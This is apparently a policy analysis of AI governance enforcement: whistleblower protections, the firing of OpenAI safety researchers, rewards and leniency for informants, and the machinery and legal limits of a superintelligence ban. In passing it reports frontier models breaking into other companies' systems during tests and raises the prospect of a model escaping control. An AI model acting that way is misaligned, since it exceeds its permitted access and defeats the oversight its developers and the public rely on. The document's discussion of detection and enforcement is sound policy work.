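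Cases started by whistleblowers produced around 70% of the government's civil fraud recoveries between 1987 and 2023, or nearly $53 billion, according to *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* by the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto. The firm represents whistleblowers, though its figures come from the Justice Department. They measure money recovered, not the share of frauds that somebody reported. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light.

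Rewarding informants may deter violations as well as expose them. Since 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act has offered people who report securities violations 10% to 30% of the penalties when these exceed $1 million. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) compared companies for which such rewards were new with companies already subject to similar state laws. They estimated that the rewards cut accounting fraud by 12% to 22%.

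Cartels provide the best evidence on leniency, because a price-fixing agreement is secret and every member can prove it. In 1993 the US Justice Department began guaranteeing immunity to the first company to confess before an investigation started. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Nathan Miller (2009) found that cartel discoveries jumped after the change and then fell below their old level, as one would expect if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. He estimated that it raised the detection rate by about 60% and cut cartel formation by about as much. Nobody can count the cartels that stayed hidden, so the second estimate depends heavily on his model.

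In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for running a 14-year cartel. MAN, another member, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

### What California protects

California's SB 53 gives some employees broader reporting rights than others, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Any employee may report a violation of the law, including SB 53 itself, because California's general labour code already protected such reports. A "covered employee", one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may also report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. In both cases, the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe what they report.

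The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It requires that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

A covered employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief officers and directors on reports every quarter. Luskin (2025) notes in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that officers and directors accused in a report are left out of the briefing.

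An employee whose report contributed to her dismissal can sue, and the company must then prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can order a temporary halt to the retaliation and make the company pay her lawyers. Luskin complains that the law doesn't spell out back pay or damages, but LawAI expects a successful plaintiff to receive damages. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with a maximum of $1 million for other violations of SB 53.

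These rules are poorly suited to reporting hidden development. A secret training run does not in itself violate SB 53, so an engineer who discovers one must connect it to something the law covers, such as a misleading public statement or a confidential summary of internal risks that omits the model. She may never have seen such a summary. If she isn't a covered employee and can't identify a violation, she has no clear protection under SB 53.

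### The late amendments

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and officers as well as employees. Amendments in the first week of September 2025 removed the protections for everyone except employees and restricted what people could report, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and they do much of the testing. The newspaper found that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways protect contractors and cover reports of any safety hazard.

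Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He argued that if too many people qualified, more of them would use the protections unfairly, and that developers had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, called it a "very bold new step" because it protects reports about practices that may be lawful.

Wiener has a point about California, whose general whistleblower law covers only violations. A covered employee can report a danger before it causes harm, and any employee can report a false statement that has hurt no one, so the San Francisco Public Press goes too far in concluding that SB 53 protects nobody until harm occurs. Gandhi's argument about trade secrets is weak because SB 53 protects reports to officials and within the company, not to newspapers. Letting contractors use the same channels would not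 make anything public. Excluding them is therefore hard to justify, particularly as a company could staff a secret project with contractors.

### New York, Illinois, Europe and Congress

| Law | Status | Whom it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and labour code | In force | Employees; safety staff have wider rights | Violations; for safety staff, also catastrophic dangers |
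| New York Labor Law, section 740 | In force | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Violations; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety |
| Illinois SB 315 and general Whistleblower Act | General act in force; SB 315 from 1 January 2027 | Employees | Violations; substantial and specific dangers |
| EU whistleblower directive | Covers breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Staff, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and others with a work connection | Breaches of EU law |
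| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Violations of federal law; substantial and specific dangers |

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause, so employees there rely on the state's general whistleblower law. That law is broader than California's because it covers a danger to even one person. However, an employee must usually try to tell her employer before she goes to a public body, which would give the company time to hide the evidence. The law makes an exception if she reasonably believes that telling her employer would lead to the destruction of evidence, and anyone reporting a hidden model should be able to use it.

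Illinois will add specific protection for people who report violations of its AI law. Its general Whistleblower Act has already protected people who report substantial and specific dangers since January 2025, so an Illinois engineer can qualify for protection without showing that 50 people might die.

The EU directive protects the widest group, including colleagues and relatives who might suffer for someone else's report. It puts the burden of proof on the employer, and it lets a person go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger is imminent. The AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025, about eight months before the directive's protections extended to the AI Act. An engineer in San Francisco can use the channel, but she would struggle to enforce European employment rights against an American employer. The directive also covers only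 reports of breaches of EU law, and lawyers still dispute whether the AI Act applies to a model that nobody has released.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The protections were still a proposal in August, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Progress in the House has also been slow. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of those bills had reached the floor by 17 September.

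The federal bill would let people report to Congress, the attorney general, a regulator or a superior. It would provide for reinstatement and double back pay, and stop companies from using confidentiality agreements or private arbitration against a whistleblower. A complaint would go first to the Labor Department, but after 180 days the employee could take it to a federal jury, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

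Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, support the bill but list several gaps. The bill protects a report about a danger only if the company failed "to appropriately respond", so an employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. It doesn't cover violations of state law, although the states have passed nearly all of America's rules on frontier AI. It is unclear whether it stops a company from taking back a whistleblower's shares. It also leaves out employees of independent evaluators. Outsiders like the METR staff who worked inside Anthropic in October might notice an undeclared model, but the bill wouldn't protect them from retaliation by Anthropic.

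The same group would fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide revenue for retaliation. For the invented company, that would be up to $300 million, compared with $10,000 in California today.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, the company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

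The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, but gave him no further details. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

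More details came out later in the month. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research group Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. OpenAI also had reason to be nervous because police had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

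Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the messages. The case also doesn't show whether staff would report a hidden model, because neither side says the researchers had found one or gone to a government. It does expose a gap in SB 53. The law's list of protected recipients doesn't include METR or Redwood Research, so it may not help the researchers even if their account is entirely correct.

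The dismissals could still discourage other employees from reporting. If they halved each person's chance of reporting from 1% to 0.5%, the chance that at least one of 200 people would expose a project would fall from 87% to 63%, which would no longer be enough to deter the invented company. But the dismissals could also increase reporting, by persuading worried staff to avoid informal contacts and go straight to the attorney general. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish yearly figures on reports from covered employees. These may give some idea of the effect, although there are no earlier figures to compare them with.

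Two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a letter twenty House Democrats sent OpenAI on 29 October. Executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, Constantin reports, and OpenAI left the warnings out of its August reply to an earlier congressional letter. The lawmakers relied on The New York Times for the exchange. If the account is accurate, the two employees were willing to raise concerns, but only with the people who had chosen the policy.

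Others speak publicly after they leave. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September, warned that AI could become too powerful to control, and agreed to testify at a New York City Council hearing the following month, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). A general warning like his is less risky than revealing a particular secret project, which might breach a confidentiality agreement and incriminate former colleagues.

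### Paying for information

None of these AI laws pays informants. If only 20 people knew a secret, a reward that raised each person's chance of reporting it from 1% to 6% would raise the chance of exposure from 18% to 71%, just enough to deter the hypothetical company. In Diekmann's model, if each insider's loss from reporting falls from 30% to 10% of their gain from exposure, the chance that all 20 stay silent falls from 28% to 9%.

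A reward set as a share of the fine works only if the fine is large. At the Dodd-Frank maximum of 30%, an insider would receive $300,000 from California's $1 million penalty, which wouldn't have compensated Kokotajlo for his shares. Even 10% of the EU's maximum fine on the invented company would be $90 million. To offer large enough rewards, American states would have to raise their penalties or set a fixed award, perhaps funded by a levy on large developers.

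Paying informants a share of the fine also tempts them to wait until the violation, and the reward, have grown. Delay is harmful in fraud cases and worse with an AI model, which might escape or help build its successor in the meantime. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay. An AI law could go further and give the largest awards to people who report before training finishes.

Leniency works on people who have something to confess. The executive in the earlier example gets shares worth $50 million if the secret project succeeds. If the authority exposes it, she loses $10 million in salary and faces a prison term that she would pay $100 million to avoid. Without leniency, she loses the equivalent of $110 million by confessing, so she keeps quiet unless exposure is certain. If the first person to confess gets immunity from prison, she gives up only the salary and the shares, and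 confessing is better for her once she thinks the chance of exposure is above 37.5%. Adding a $20 million reward would lower that threshold to 25%.

Each manager has to consider the chance that a colleague will confess first, so one manager's nervousness makes the others more nervous. Leniency breaks up cartels this way, but it should work less well within a single company, whose managers see each other daily and share a stake in its success. It may work better on suppliers. A cloud provider or data centre contractor that helped to hide a training run has its own lawyers and its own liability, and little reason to accept punishment to protect the developer. Immunity shouldn't extend to whoever organised the scheme, or an executive could start one knowing that she could escape punishment by confessing.

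Paying for reports will attract bad ones. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, more than half of them from two people, and paid awards to 47 people. The AI Office's safety unit, with around 40 staff, couldn't investigate that many. But the extra reports that rewards bring in don't seem to be mostly worthless. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that stronger cash incentives under the False Claims Act increased the number of lawsuits, the share that the government joined and the share that ended in a settlement. An authority can limit bad reports by asking for specifics, such as a location, a date or a project name, and by barring people who repeatedly send in worthless ones.

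Leaked secrets are the more serious risk in AI. A dishonest employee could copy a model's weights and claim to be gathering evidence, and a foreign intelligence service could pose as a regulator's reporting channel. American law already gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret to the government in confidence, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A covered employee in California who reports a lawful but dangerous model may therefore not have this immunity.

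Legislators could extend that immunity to reports of dangers and limit it to the information an authority needs to start an investigation. An informant rarely has to hand over weights or designs. Once inspectors know which building the chips are in and who signed the false declaration, they can secure the evidence themselves. Where the law gives them no right to enter, they would need a warrant or a subpoena, and the company would learn from a subpoena that somebody had talked.

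## What would enforcing a ban on certain systems require, and what could go wrong?

No current law bars a company from training a model on the grounds that it would be too capable. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would do so. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports a British bill with the same aim.

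The American bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting development and get final approval before public deployment (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The bill faces long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

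In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), the sponsors mainly argue that companies are losing control of systems they don't fully understand. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have admitted that their AI broke into other companies' systems. If a model can do that during a test, a check just before release comes too late. The sponsors add that all three companies once promised to stop or pause if the technology outpaced their safeguards, and that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise.

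The bill's broadest provision covers "precursor" traits, which could lead to superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six such traits, and even purely internal use would count as deployment. One trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can already automate such research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw models that frontier developers have already built.

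A ban on traits is also hard to obey, because a developer may discover the trait only after training the model. A compute limit is easier to obey, because a company can calculate before a training run whether it will exceed the limit. Two of the international proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would require a licence for training above 10^25 operations and forbid it above 10^27.

### The machinery of a ban

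*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures that a halt might use and rates how ready each one is. All three authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates a halt. The table applies their ratings to what one country would need.

| Requirement | How it would work | Technical readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
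| Licences | Officials approve a training run before it starts | High for compute limits, medium for capability limits |
| Registered chips | Chip makers and distributors report shipments; inspectors check inventories | High, but low for chips that report their own location |
| Resident inspectors | Officials watch data centres continuously; audit teams work inside developers | High for data centres, medium for developers |
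| Power to halt work | Officials restrict or shut off chips at the data centre | High, but low for controls built into chips |
| Criminal liability | Courts can imprison people responsible for violations | Not rated, because it is a legal measure |

A high rating means only that no technical obstacle remains. The government would still need staff and legal powers. If five developers had ten sites each and the department kept three inspectors at every site, it would need 150 inspectors, slightly more than the staff of the EU's AI Office.

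The authority to halt work is the simplest of these measures to use. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that officials could cut off a whole data centre's electricity from a single point, even if they couldn't tell what its chips were doing. But that would also disrupt service for every lawful customer who relied on the site.

The bill's penalties are far heavier than those in existing AI laws. According to Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, companies face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution, and individuals face up to 20 years in prison. If the invented company from the earlier examples were worth $300 billion, a 0.7% chance of dissolution would outweigh its $2 billion gain. By contrast, the bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. At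 that rate, a violation would have to last five and a half years to cost the company $2 billion.

The threat of dissolution works only if companies believe it. If the company expected the government to dissolve it in one case out of fifty and otherwise do nothing, the probability of detection needed to deter it would rise from 0.7% to 33%. A company might also expect superintelligence to bring it far more than $2 billion. If it expected to gain another $300 billion, deterring it would require a 50% chance of dissolution.

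Reason also reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. This would make executives easier to convict, because a prosecutor would only have to prove that an executive ignored a serious risk that the system was illegal, not that she knew it was. But no test can currently establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, so even careful engineers might fear prosecution. The law would be fairer if it specified which tests a developer must run to show reasonable care.

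### Why research is harder to police than data centres

If a country banned only large training runs, researchers could keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from smaller ones. Advocates of a halt therefore also want to restrict some research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance but leaves open which research they should ban.

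Research needs far less equipment than training a frontier model. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Eight of these chips draw about 8 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

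Some research is harder to hide. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need more chips. Few people have the necessary skills, perhaps tens of thousands worldwide. Many of them would stop if their work became a crime, and investors would withdraw. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its previous level.

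That guess matters for detection. If progress were proportional to effort, the computing power needed for a given capability would take 10 to 100 years to fall by two-thirds, instead of one year as now, and large training runs would stay detectable for much longer. But AI systems, which are easy to copy and harder to detect than people, may soon do most of the research, and a secret project would then need only chips.

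Scher would require organisations relatively likely to do forbidden research, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, to declare themselves and accept monitoring. Full-time auditors from the authority would work inside some of them, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants. Software would read code and experiment logs and alert a person only when it found possible forbidden research. The auditors would need a way to confirm that the software had checked everything and that nobody had tricked it.

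These organisations would also register research plans in advance. Registration would mainly prevent accidental violations, but it would also make deliberate ones easier to prove, because a company could hardly claim that an unregistered project was a misunderstanding. Five or more employees from different divisions might have to sign regular statements that no forbidden research was under way. Scher doubts that such statements would stop a highly competent cheat, but they would show technical staff what the company was telling the authority.

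Inspectors would also check the code of each training run in monitored data centres for unfamiliar methods. A secret project might invent a better method on a few hidden chips, but it would risk discovery if it then used that method on a large declared cluster.

### Would companies hide what they now disclose?

The sponsors learned of this summer's incidents largely because the companies disclosed them. Under the bill, such a disclosure might help show that a company possessed an illegal system. That risk, like the threat of lawsuits, would give developers a reason to stop testing for precursor traits or to keep the results out of their records.

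A grace period would help with models that already exist, for example by giving companies 90 days to declare them and surrender or modify them without penalty. After that, the law could punish a company more heavily for failing to report a banned trait than for creating one by accident, as long as it stopped work when it discovered the trait.

Supporters of a ban can also argue that it would reduce the amount of banned work, even if the remaining work was better hidden. Suppose 100 projects disclose their work today, and a ban ends 95 of them while five continue in secret. The authority would know less about those five, but far fewer projects could go wrong. This argument is weaker if the five are the most reckless.

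### Would they move abroad?

In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), a physicist and former US energy official, argues that an AI company that found supervision intolerable could relocate, spread its work across several places or publish its models. A bank can't escape its supervisors this way because it needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. Koonin is right that AI companies have no such ties, but some parts of a developer's business would be much harder to move than others.

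Staff can move abroad most easily. A democracy can't reasonably forbid engineers to emigrate, and a few hundred key employees could take most of a developer's know-how with them. But a government can regulate what its citizens do abroad. Since 2022 the United States has required Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips.

Chips are harder to move abroad because the US government can block their export. A separate bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would pause new AI data centres and restrict exports of computing equipment to countries without similar protections, according to Converge Digest. Because so few firms make advanced chips, a developer couldn't easily buy them from a supplier outside American influence. But it could rent chips that are already abroad. A ban would have to cover these rentals, which the foreign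 cloud provider might have no duty to report to the US government.

A developer that moves may also lose its customers. If the invented company earned half of its $30 billion turnover in the United States, losing that market would cost it $15 billion a year in sales. Smaller countries have much less leverage. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, argue that only a handful of states can enforce their digital rules abroad, and that others should cooperate through international standards. Even the threat of losing the American market would not deter a company that sold only ordinary products there and secretly used a banned model in another country.

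The fear that developers will relocate is strongest when one country acts alone. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, but opposes a permanent, unilateral ban. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements. Roll Call reports that President Trump has rejected what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

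### Privacy, trade secrets and free research

Some of the proposed measures are very intrusive. Scher considers monitoring software on researchers' work devices, secure offices where they couldn't bring their phones, and official review of papers before publication. Barnett and colleagues include tracking key researchers' locations and employers. The institute's draft agreement would also reach well beyond large companies, because it would monitor training above 10^22 operations, which sixteen chips like those in the earlier examples would complete in 18 days.

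Secure rooms and software that reports only violations could protect many trade secrets, as they can in an audit. Academic freedom is harder to protect. American courts rarely let the government block publication in advance. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. Officials would usually find it harder to judge whether an AI paper is dangerous than whether a weapon design is, so they would probably suppress some harmless work and miss some dangerous work.

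Applying the strictest measures only to declared companies would spare most researchers, but small groups would then be the natural place to continue forbidden work. A machine with eight chips fits in a private home, where legal protection against searches is strongest.

### Could American inspectors arrive without a warrant?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and this protection covers business premises. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a workplace safety inspector from OSHA tried to inspect the non-public part of an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho. The owner asked for a warrant, but the inspector had none. The Supreme Court ruled for the owner, even though the statute authorised such inspections.

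The ruling still allowed surprise inspections, because a judge could issue a warrant without telling the firm. The Court said that OSHA did not need evidence of a violation to get one. The agency could instead show the judge that it had chosen the firm under a general plan based on neutral criteria.

In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard that had uncovered stolen cars. The police acted under a state law on vehicle dismantlers, and the Court applied an exception to the warrant requirement for closely regulated businesses. Such inspections must serve a substantial public interest and be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must limit officials' discretion enough to substitute for a warrant. The Court had approved warrantless inspections of mines on similar grounds in 1981, partly because the law required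 a fixed number of visits each year.

In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court kept the exception narrow. The city required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck down the rule because owners had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before they faced punishment. It also said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and vehicle junkyards. It declined to add hotels because nothing inherent in running one poses a clear and significant risk to the public.

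An AI developer would probably fall outside the exception today, because few rules govern its work. Under a ban with licences and registered chips, the government could argue that AI resembled mining or firearms dealing, and it would certainly claim that AI posed a serious public risk. A court might still hesitate to add a fifth industry to the exception. Congress would therefore be safer to provide for warrants under the *Barlow's* rule. A public random draw from all registered data centres would be a neutral plan, and it would also commit the government to inspecting, as game theorists recommend. Inspectors could still arrive unannounced.

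After *Patel*, a company should normally have a chance to challenge a demand for records before it faces a penalty. That could give a dishonest company time to alter the records, but the Court suggested that officers who suspected tampering could guard a hotel's register until a hearing. Inspectors could similarly secure an AI company's server while a judge considered the company's objection.

Long prison sentences complicate inspections. Officials whose main purpose is to gather evidence for a prosecution generally need an ordinary criminal warrant, based on specific grounds for suspecting a crime. A department that wanted both routine inspections and 20-year sentences would have to keep its inspectors' work separate from criminal investigations, or risk having courts exclude evidence. Tracking researchers without a warrant would also face legal difficulties, because the Supreme Court held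 in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to obtain records of a phone's past movements.

### Could the government abuse these powers?

A department that can refuse permission to develop AI could favour the president's allies or punish a company that criticised the president. Officials might use monitoring meant for AI research to watch journalists' sources or political opponents. Scher warns that bad actors could use some of these mechanisms for political repression, and Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would greatly expand governments' authority over AI.

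A ban that exempted the armed forces or intelligence agencies could be even worse, because it would stop private companies from building the most powerful systems but leave the state free to build them in secret.

Advocates reply that power is already concentrating in a few unelected companies. Barnett and colleagues list extreme concentration of power among the dangers that a halt should prevent, and argue that controlling dangerous AI after its release would take far more invasive measures. The government also already has considerable power over developers. In June it made Anthropic withdraw two models under export controls, without a published standard for doing so. A statute with written criteria, published reasons and a right of appeal could give officials less discretion than they have now.

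Some powers are also easier to abuse than others. Secure channels for whistleblowers intrude very little, while monitoring software on thousands of researchers' computers gives whoever controls it a lot of information. Congress could start with the less intrusive measures and give the more intrusive ones an expiry date.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

Koonin opposes requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model. He thinks formal safety tests can't cover the many ways people might use one. He also thinks rules that slow American companies but not their rivals would give the lead to less accountable governments, and that the benefits of AI, such as better diagnosis and faster drug discovery, are too popular for any government to restrain development indefinitely.

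One factual dispute is whether anyone can recognise forbidden work. Koonin writes that a 70-billion-parameter model training on a rented cluster is indistinguishable from a weather forecast. Training such a model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 2,000 chips for 90 days. Satellites would probably miss a site of that size, but the cloud provider would have records of the job. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier could usually tell training from scientific simulation when nobody disguised the work. Koonin's claim is therefore too strong for rented chips, but Scher's account of research shows that it is much closer to the truth for small hidden experiments.

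Koonin also expects authoritarian states to cheat on any agreement because nobody could verify their compliance, while advocates hope that control of the chip supply would make large violations visible. Who is right depends partly on how many chips such states already have in places that outsiders can't inspect, which intelligence agencies could estimate. It also depends on how fast the amount of computing needed for a dangerous capability keeps falling, and on whether a research ban would slow that decline as much as Scher guesses.

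People could still disagree about a ban even with better evidence. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who supports the bill in a personal capacity, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the current path is an existential catastrophe. Someone who agrees may accept an imperfect ban and the loss of some medical progress. Koonin, who considers the risks real but restraint unworkable, would rather invest in defences against misuse.

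Koonin and Scher agree more on record-keeping. Koonin would make frontier developers document their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and open those files to a government body that could require changes. Scher also proposes records that inspectors could request. Koonin warns that documentation duties can turn into "compliance theater". To prevent that, officials would need a right to enter developers' buildings and compare the files with what was happening there.
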